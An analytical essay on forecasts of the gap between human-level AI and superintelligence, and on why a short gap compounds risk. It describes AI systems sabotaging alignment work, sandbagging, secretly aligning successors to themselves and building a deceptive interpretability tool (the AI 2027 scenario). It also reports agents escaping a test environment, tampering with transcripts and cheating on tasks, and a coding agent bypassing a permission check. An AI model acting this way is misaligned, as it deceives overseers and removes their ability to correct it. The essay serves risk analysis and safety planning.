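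A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have responded by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. AI research suits this method well, because an AI agent can change a training program and measure whether the model learns faster. Feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive, so the method is less suitable there.

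The interval might be longer if AI improves faster in some fields than in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research depends only on the narrow ones. AI could therefore become vastly better at improving algorithms while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check, and superintelligence might then arrive years after AI research had sharply accelerated. But the gap could also close suddenly, because an AI that was superhuman only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and then quickly pick up the missing skills.

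### Tasks that resist automation

A few tasks that AI can't do might delay all the others. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the speed-up in any field of research depends on how many of its tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates how much partial automation could increase AI research output. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, humans have to do the other 10%, and AI labour is unlimited. If every task is strictly necessary, output can rise at most tenfold, as all the humans move to the remaining tenth of the work. If extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for less work on the others, the ceiling is higher. It is about 370 times the original output under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well tasks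 substitute for each other. Automating 99% of the tasks raises the two ceilings to 100 times and about 134,000 times the original output.

A software intelligence explosion requires AI to keep taking over the remaining human tasks quickly and AI labour to keep getting cheaper. If AI labour doesn't get cheaper, automating more tasks only spreads the same amount of it more thinly. Tadepalli estimates the returns for the two conditions separately, and both returns have to be above 1.

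For the first condition, Tadepalli uses data from the evaluation organisation METR on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold. The return for cheaper AI labour is only 1.07.

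Both figures have wide ranges. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from the past. The results depended heavily on one input, how quickly the computing power AI needs for a given task falls. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest decline and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

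Tasks that resist automation probably do more to delay the start of the interval than to lengthen it, because early transformative AI can by definition do most of the work. The exception would be if a few remaining tasks, such as choosing which research direction to pursue, could not be automated for years. In Epoch's trials, current models were weak at choosing research directions.

### Training runs and sequential work

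Even if AI does all the research, some steps still take a minimum amount of time. Training is probably the most important of these, since frontier runs can take three months or more. If every round needed a new three-month run, a developer could complete at most four rounds a year, and a ten-round interval would last at least two and a half years.

Developers have two main ways to reduce the delay caused by long training runs. They can keep improving an existing model with additional training, or use more efficient training methods to make the runs shorter. But any efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to improve the model. If training becomes four times as efficient, a developer whose runs took three months can train a model of the same ability in about three weeks, or a much better one in three months. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either method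 could reduce the delay.

Some thinking has to happen in sequence too, which limits how much a large workforce can help. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Standard growth models omit this constraint, so progress in them can be arbitrarily fast if the workforce is large enough.

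Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools can raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time. The outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the standard prediction of an explosion holds. If they fall somewhat behind, the explosion still comes, but later. If they improve slowly enough, automation makes progress permanently faster but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

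AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Every new copy starts with the same knowledge, and copies can share code and experimental records without months of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number that can work together. But copies also share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

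Researchers could already measure how much adding AI agents speeds up research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. This seems one of the cheapest ways to improve estimates of the interval's length, although a limit found on a small problem might not apply to AI research as a whole.

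### Physical experiments

The frictions described so far apply to work on computers. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that the physical world sets a stricter limit. A more intelligent scientist can choose better hypotheses to test, but each test still takes the same amount of time. If developing a drug requires ten trials in sequence and each lasts six months, even a scientist who always picks the right trial needs five years.

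Luuk tested the argument with a simulation in which an agent searches for useful discoveries by trying one hypothesis at a time. The agent's intelligence is the chance that it goes straight to the best hypothesis available; otherwise it picks one at random. An agent with a 90% chance can never be more than nine times as fast as one with a 10% chance, however many useless hypotheses there are. A perfect agent needed about nine units of time to finish when tests were quick, and about 900 when each test took 100 times as long.

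The simulation illustrates the argument more than it supports it, because Luuk built in the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. Scientists can sometimes settle several questions with one experiment, run many experiments in parallel, or replace some of them with calculations. The ninefold limit also comes from the numbers chosen for the two agents. Still, it seems right that the need for physical tests limits how much intelligence can speed up research. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, and more intelligence would not have removed the need to build a particle accelerator.

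Luuk accepts that the argument is much weaker in purely digital fields, where tests run at computer speed. AI research is mostly digital, so slow physical experiments probably won't stop AI from rapidly improving AI software. They matter more towards the end of the interval, when AI may be able to learn the skills it still lacks only from laboratories, factories or hospitals.

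## Estimates of how long the interval will be

Most forecasts published since 2023 put the interval at between a few months and a few years. A decade earlier, experts thought it could easily last decades. The estimates are hard to compare because forecasters use different milestones for the start and end of the interval. The length of the interval is also a separate question from when early transformative AI will arrive, so someone can expect early transformative AI next year and still think superintelligence will take another ten years.

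Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013 and got about 170 replies. Davidson later simulated AI research and the spending that funds it, and reported the lessons in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a takeoff forecast. In December, the AI Futures Project followed it with the AI Futures Model, a simulation whose assumptions readers can change.

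| Forecast | Start | End | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human | AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% chance of two years or less, 75% chance of 30 years or less (median answers) |
| Davidson's 2023 report | AI that can do about all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional | AI that very significantly surpasses humans at about all cognitive tasks | Probably less than a year |
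| *AI 2027* | AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | Superintelligence | About a year, with wide error margins |
| AI Futures Model, with Lifland's adjustments | AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff | Superintelligence | 30% chance of less than one year, 60% chance of less than three |

*AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model start counting when an AI can do all of a company's coding. This is before early transformative AI, because such an AI may still be bad at deciding which experiments to run. On their assumptions, the interval between early transformative AI and superintelligence would therefore be shorter than the table shows.

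The survey's respondents had little to base their opinions on, since no AI system in 2013 could do AI research. The most-cited researchers in the sample expected a slower takeoff than the rest, with median answers of a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 50% chance within 30 years.

Davidson's simulation mostly concerns the period before the interval. He guessed that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of them. He then simulated how long developers would take to get from the weaker AI to the stronger one as spending rose and AI took over some of the research. He gave a 25% chance that it would take less than a year and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. The 25% rises to about 40% if the stronger AI needs 10^31 calculations to train (using 2020 algorithms)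 instead of the 10^36 he assumed.

His estimate for the interval itself assumes that humanity doesn't choose to slow down, although he thought it definitely should. He based the estimate on the massive amount of labour that AI would supply for AI research, so it depends on how well that labour can be turned into progress when computing power and training time are limited.

### The AI Futures Model

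The AI Futures Model deals with those limits more directly. It centers on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, better coding helps less and less, because a company has limited computing power for experiments. Further progress then depends on learning more from each experiment. If the AI systems' taste improves faster than good ideas run out, progress accelerates. In some simulations, superintelligence follows a SAR within months. In others, the acceleration dies out, and superintelligence arrives only after computing power has grown.

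The unadjusted model gave a 43% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with automating the wider economy. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later changed the model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

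The model's builders had data for only some of its inputs and guessed the rest. They call the model's link between skill at AI research and skill at everything else very rough. That link matters a lot for the interval because superintelligence has to be good at nearly everything. Kokotajlo also said he didn't trust the model very much on when AI would reach earlier milestones, and trusted it even less on the speed of takeoff.

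### The November 2026 update

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's coders was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

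Together, these date forecasts imply a good chance of a short gap between a SAR and TED-AI. For example, a forecaster might give a SAR a 75% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. TED-AI has to be excellent at AI research as well as everything else, so it shouldn't arrive before a SAR. TED-AI therefore also arrives before 2028 in two-thirds of the futures where a SAR does. No SAR exists yet, so the gap in those futures is about a year at most. The full interval would be somewhat longer, because TED-AI falls short of superintelligence.

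The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

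Important evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

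METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), which matches the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. At that rate, Anthropic makes 17 months of progress in 10 months. Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by much less, because progress also depends on computing power. In August, the probability of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three.

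### From a speed-up to an interval

A faster pace today isn't enough to estimate how long the interval will last. Several methods in the November update extend a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic, until it reaches the level of a SAR. They give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a SAR's arrival. However, they don't account for how further automation would change the pace, so they are of little use for predicting what happens afterward.

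Lifland and colleagues kept only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those simulations was February 2027. When the researchers also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth.

Filtering helps to choose between settings of the model, but it can't correct a mistake that all the simulations share. The rough link between research skill and general ability could contain such a mistake. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't confidently explain why the model had underestimated the acceleration so badly. This is a good reason to be cautious about its forecasts for the months after a SAR, when progress would be far faster than anything anyone has observed.

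A toy model by Davidson puts superintelligence around a year away. Lifland and colleagues infer that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive some time in 2027, which makes the interval less than a year. But the toy model assumes a software intelligence explosion. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar date by naive extrapolation, if the acceleration compounds. Both results are best read as estimates of the interval if the feedback is strong.

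Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* allows for weaker feedback in estimating what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The researchers chose wide ranges for their inputs, partly by judgement. For example, they assumed that full automation would initially speed up progress by between 2 and 32 times.

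The estimate has a definite starting point but no definite endpoint. If superintelligence is three years of ordinary progress beyond early transformative AI, the figures suggest that the interval will probably last less than a year. If it is ten years beyond, an interval that short is unlikely. Nobody has a good way to measure that distance, which affects the estimate as much as any of the inputs.

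### Doubts about the acceleration

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence from Anthropic. The company had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding matters more for the length of the interval than the twofold figure does, because a one-off doubling of the pace would leave a long interval fairly long. The finding is hard to judge from outside the company, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

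In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that AI played a smaller part in the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in experimental computing power is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. He cites a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth of experimental computing power speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

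If speed-ups multiply, AI and everything else would then account for a factor of about 1.6 in a twofold acceleration. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, from the data on all developers, they would account for a factor of only about 1.13. Only Anthropic and the people it has told know how much its experimental computing power has grown.

Tadepalli also distrusts what employees report about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that their work was sped up by as much as 12-fold in October, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. He calculates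 that this corresponds to people working about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress being about 1.1 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be larger, but not much larger.

His other objection is the most relevant to the interval. METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, which could happen without quickly leading to AI that is better than experts at everything. People who expect a long interval often argue that this later step needs data from outside AI research that companies can't collect quickly. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. He seems right that the METR findings should move the expected date of a SAR much more than the expected time from a SAR to TED-AI. The findings are still some evidence about the interval, because a short interval requires at least that AI can speed up AI research considerably, and they show that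 it already can.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

A second set of data became public after the November update. A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, the main stage of its training. Its average error is the pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

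This could be a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls a more mundane explanation the hypothesis to beat. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then produced a model in about March 2026 that Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this explanation, the line is steep because OpenAI was clearing a backlog, and the decline should slow once it has caught up. The line covers less than a year of models, which is too little data so far to tell the two explanations apart.

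Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

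OpenAI's losses have recently fallen faster than their earlier trend, but two broader capability measures show no such break. METR researchers suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even if the faster decline continues, extrapolating it can't show how long the interval will be, because nobody knows what loss a superintelligence would have.

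### Slow change in the physical world

Many people who think human-level AI is close still expect the world to change slowly. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that this explains much of the remaining disagreement about how dangerous AI is. She thinks many of the people who aren't very worried about catastrophe expect human-level AI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

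She proposes making the disagreement concrete by asking how fast technologies such as batteries, materials and robots would advance if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. She measures speed by how many years of progress, at the pace of the last 20 years, the fields would make in each calendar year. A decade's worth of progress would take five years if the answer is two, and about five weeks if it is 100.

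In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations adapt slowly however quickly the technology improves. Davidson took a milder view in his 2023 report. He thought AI would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, even though it would become capable of them much sooner. New technologies such as computers took decades to noticeably affect economic growth, workers whose jobs are at risk will resist, and people will be cautious about handing over important decisions.

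The evidence that technologies spread slowly is strong, but most of it concerns how long people take to use a capability that already exists. An AI company could build superintelligence within a year of early transformative AI while most offices and factories still worked much as before. Slow physical change would lengthen the interval only if AI needed new chips or laboratory experiments to keep improving.

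Davidson's ten-year estimate also applies only if the AI is aligned. If it isn't, he expects its impact to grow faster than its capabilities. Human caution and regulation would limit its influence until misaligned systems realised that together they could disempower humanity, and they could then override those limits very suddenly. He thinks the economy will probably have changed a lot by then, but gives about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity will arrive before AI is adding $3 trillion a year to world output.

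## How a short interval merges the two risks

If superintelligence arrives years after human-level AI, people can deal with the dangers of each stage in turn. They can find and fix what is wrong with human-level systems, then build more powerful systems on the result. If superintelligence arrives after only a few months, any fault they have missed will probably still be there when AI becomes too capable to correct. The two risks then merge, because the safety of superintelligence depends on how safe the first human-level systems were.

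Suppose, for illustration, that the first human-level system has a dangerous fault, and that people take an average of six months (an invented figure) to find and fix it, with the same chance of success at every moment. The chance that the fault remains when superintelligence arrives T months later is e^(−T/6), which is about 61% for three months and 0.25% for three years. The real risk could be higher, because faults may get harder to find as systems improve, and new models may introduce new ones.

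### Human responses take too long

Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so they would come too late if work on them began only after dangerous capabilities had arrived. They want governments to prepare measures in advance, such as emergency plans and ways to pause particular AI workloads in data centres, and activate them as evidence comes in. A short interval also leaves companies and countries less time to agree to slow down.

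Even finding out what went wrong takes time. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a brief independent investigation in August. Roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and they had tried to tamper with their own transcripts, the records investigators rely on. The investigation was quick by ordinary standards. But if the interval lasted three months, a month-long investigation would use up a third of it before anyone had decided what to change, and the developer might already have replaced the systems involved.

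### Bigger jumps between models

Ord points out that rapid self-improvement could make the jump in capability from one model to the next much larger, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

Suppose a developer releases a model every three months. After ten months of progress at the ordinary pace, its models start trying to deceive their overseers, and after 25 months they do it too well for anyone to catch them. At the ordinary pace, the developer releases five models that deceive clumsily, at 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 months, and each is a chance to notice the problem and work on it. If progress becomes ten times as fast and releases still come every three months, the first new model has the equivalent of 30 months of ordinary progress behind it, so the first model to attempt deception is already too good at it to be caught.

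This can happen even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up, or a decade of progress each year, would already bring many of the dangers.

### How successors inherit faults

A fault matters much more if the faulty system helps to build the next one. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later AIs, and Chan and colleagues describe the same danger as "poisoning" successors. For example, a misaligned AI doing research might write training data that favours its own goals, or weaken a test that would expose them.

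*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question about this choice. It asks a model to design its successor, either by aligning it with the developer's official specification or by aligning it with the model's own values while making it look to evaluators as if it follows the specification. A reassuring answer is only weak evidence, because the model may know that it is taking a test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

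Successors can also inherit faults by accident. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls or broadly misaligned behaviour, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers picked up the trait. Nature Asia cautions that the traits were simple, the mechanism is unclear, and the effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model. A developer in a hurry might well create that last condition, because the quickest way to build a successor is to train the existing model further, possibly on data it generated.

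Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe another way for a fault to spread. A coding agent finds a way around a permission check, gets a high score for finishing the task, and stores the trick as a reusable skill. A later model trained on the agent's work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the stored skill would not remove it from that model. Gong and colleagues caution that similar faults in several successors don't prove that one passed them to another, since they may all share a cause. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) leaves open whether goals and constraints survive long series of updates. Inheritance is therefore possible, but nobody knows how often it would happen or how complex the inherited goals could be.

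With a long interval, a developer that suspected such a problem could abandon the whole line of models and train a new one from scratch, without any data from the old ones. With a three-month interval, it wouldn't have time for a 100-day training run. People would then make the decisive mistake in the first stage, by trusting a faulty system to build its successor, and the harm would come in the second.

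### Dangers may speed up more than defences

Ord also argues that self-improving AI would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. AI capabilities might advance faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. He cites Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who make a more limited claim. They argue that when AI is progressing rapidly, small differences in timing can determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to counter. They think safety techniques might keep up if AI takes over safety research early enough relative to capability research.

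Chan and colleagues give a biological example of unequal speeds. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. If a virus takes 12 months of computer work to design, and a vaccine takes six months of computer work and six months of manufacturing and distribution, both are ready together. If AI makes the computer work ten times as fast, the virus is ready in about five weeks and the vaccine in more than six months.

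Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security, where AI can speed up both, although slow human organisations may still hold defenders back. Misalignment seems to fall in between. AI can run tests and propose fixes quickly, but people still have to understand the results, argue about them and decide what to do.

### A three-month example

*AI 2027* shows how these problems could combine. In the scenario, a leading American company called OpenBrain has an AI researcher, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The story then splits into two endings. In the one where the race continues, people face these decisions:

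| Month | What the AI systems do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| September | Agent-4 secretly plans to align its successor with itself | Whether to stop using Agent-4 after tests suggest that it is sabotaging alignment work |
| October | Agent-4 works on the successor, more cautiously than before | A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it |
| November | Agent-5, far better at AI research than the best human, works to protect and empower Agent-4 | The company deploys Agent-5 internally, and the president rejects a Chinese offer to negotiate a pause |
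| December | Agent-5 advises senior officials and gains influence over them | How much more autonomy to give Agent-5 |

The evidence in September is suggestive but not conclusive. An older model, Agent-3, finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if they had been using some of their ability to do the work badly. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so the company instead tries quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the fault.

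People still have the formal power to stop Agent-5 in December, but it now controls much of the evidence they would need to decide whether to. For example, it has built a tool that is supposed to reveal a model's thoughts but falsely shows them as harmless. People never get to choose Agent-5's goals, because Agent-4 sets them while designing it. The committee's October vote is the last decision people make in the story before a system far more capable than they are exists, and one changed vote would have produced a tie.

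AI 2027 is a scenario whose ending Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose, so it can't show that events would go this way. They think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 at all, in which case there would be no vote. On the other hand, Agent-4 has only a month or two to solve its own alignment problem, which could be too hard even for 300,000 copies of it. AI 2027 mentions this difficulty as a reason why a misaligned AI might try to escape instead. An escape attempt could be very dangerous, but it might also give people a clear warning while they could still act on it. If Agent-4 tried and failed to align its successor, the resulting superintelligence might have goals that neither people nor Agent-4 wanted, which would be no safer.

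### The last chance comes before the highest hazard

If the interval is short, the hazard is highest once superintelligence exists, and most of the total risk probably falls then too, as in the earlier six-month example. But the last effective chance to prevent the harm comes at or before early transformative AI.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the point of no return from the date when humans drop out of AI research and the date when AI is visibly in charge. In the *AI 2027* ending, the outcome may be settled in October or November, but daily life still looks fairly normal in December, so someone who waited for visible signs of a takeover would be too late.

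If a safeguard takes R months to build and the interval lasts T months, people must start building it at least R − T months before early transformative AI for it to be ready when superintelligence arrives. With a three-month interval, they would have to start a 12-month project at least nine months before early transformative AI, or by October 2026 if that arrived in July 2027. Developers could make this deadline later by slowing down partway through the interval.

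### Christiano's warning

In 2018, Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, but he now thinks the world may be close to a very fast one. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and even the US president could not stop them. He thinks the chance of this is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

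In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. If nearly all of the takeover risk comes from superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence built that soon would have more than a 30% chance of taking over within that year.

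Christiano thinks people would quite likely lose control during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that companies and governments might not notice in time. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the explosion. Under that plan, the safety of superintelligence depends on whether people can trust the systems that come before it.

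He also doubts that developers could safely wait until the dangerous moment to slow down, because someone might steal their models or methods and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their algorithmic work. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is good enough. He estimates this would take at least months, possibly six to 12.

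A late attempt by governments to intervene could also fail if a capable AI recruited human allies and turned people with conflicting goals against each other, a danger Christiano has warned of, according to Gibbs. Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI itself was causing the trouble or a government or technology company was abusing it.

Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gave the interview as a private citizen. He admits that few people share his view on stopping now. His probabilities are judgements rather than the output of a model, and he based them partly on METR's findings about Anthropic, some of which Tadepalli disputes. But the case for improving security early is strong whatever the exact probabilities, as long as there is a serious chance that the interval will be shorter than the six to 12 months the work might take.

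### Faster safety research and more frequent releases

AI might also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) found that automated researchers can reduce failures that people already know how to measure. But they need a benchmark to improve against, and some of the harder failures may appear only when an AI agent works on a task for days. In a short interval, the most dangerous failures may well be new ones that nobody has learned to measure. People would also need a way to check the research, because the systems doing it might be misaligned.

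More frequent releases could restore some of the lost warning. If the developer in the deception example made progress ten times as fast but released a model every nine days, it would again see five models that deceived clumsily. AI systems could run thousands of tests on each one, so the developer might learn a lot about faults that show up quickly. But all five releases would fall within about six weeks, which is too short to reveal faults that emerge after months of use and probably too short for a government to respond. Six weeks is also too short for a full training run, so the five models would probably be modified versions of one original and might share its hidden faults.

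The link between the two stages can also reduce risk, because well-aligned early human-level systems can help build aligned successors, and a short interval leaves less time for an accident or theft to interfere. In the calculation at the start of this section, 61% of dangerous faults survive a three-month interval. Superintelligence therefore has about a 30% chance of inheriting such a fault if the first system has a 50% chance of having one, and about a 3% chance if the first system's chance is only 5%.

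A short interval might therefore be fairly safe if developers had already solved alignment for human-level systems and the solution also worked for much more capable ones. Neither condition seems likely to hold soon. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that developers must recheck safety guarantees whenever the process that selects successors changes.

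## What people and institutions can learn in a long interval

A long interval gives people a chance to learn from the failures of early transformative AI before superintelligence arrives. For a lesson to be useful, someone has to notice that a system has done something wrong, find the cause and try a fix on the next model. If the fix works, other developers may adopt it or governments may require it. The fix then has to keep working on systems far more capable than the one that failed.

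Events in 2026 give a rough idea of how long the steps take. In July's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates for the first two steps below.

| Step | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | From the agents' first unauthorised message (12 May) to the alert that made OpenAI start stopping the tests (19 July) | 68 days |
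| Find the cause | From the alert to OpenAI's full report (26 August) | 38 days |
| Try a fix on the next model | One training run, assuming it takes 100 days | 100 days |
| Agree on a norm | From OpenAI's public disclosure (21 July) to voluntary federal guidance (mid-October) | About 12 weeks |
| Bring a law into force | New York's RAISE Act, from enactment (December 2025) to taking effect (January 2027) | About a year |

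The first three steps add up to 206 days, or nearly seven months. At that rate, no lesson would reach a newly trained model within a three-month interval, while a three-year interval would fit about five consecutive rounds. A law would take longer. The one-year figure for New York excludes the time lawmakers spent writing and passing the act, and the EU's AI Act took more than three years in all.

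These figures come from very few cases, and the steps can overlap. OpenAI had new safeguards running within weeks, without waiting for a new model.

### Noticing and explaining a failure

OpenAI could have noticed sooner. One of its teams saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. They treated the outage as a security problem, closed the known holes and rebuilt the affected service. The agents found new ways around the restrictions the day the rebuild finished.

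The later investigation found that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. It also found that the agents rarely gave up, and that earlier training had rewarded some of their more elaborate cheating. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken or impossible task, ask for clarification, or stop. Addressing these causes could prevent failures in software that had nothing to do with the July incident, whereas closing a particular security hole can't.

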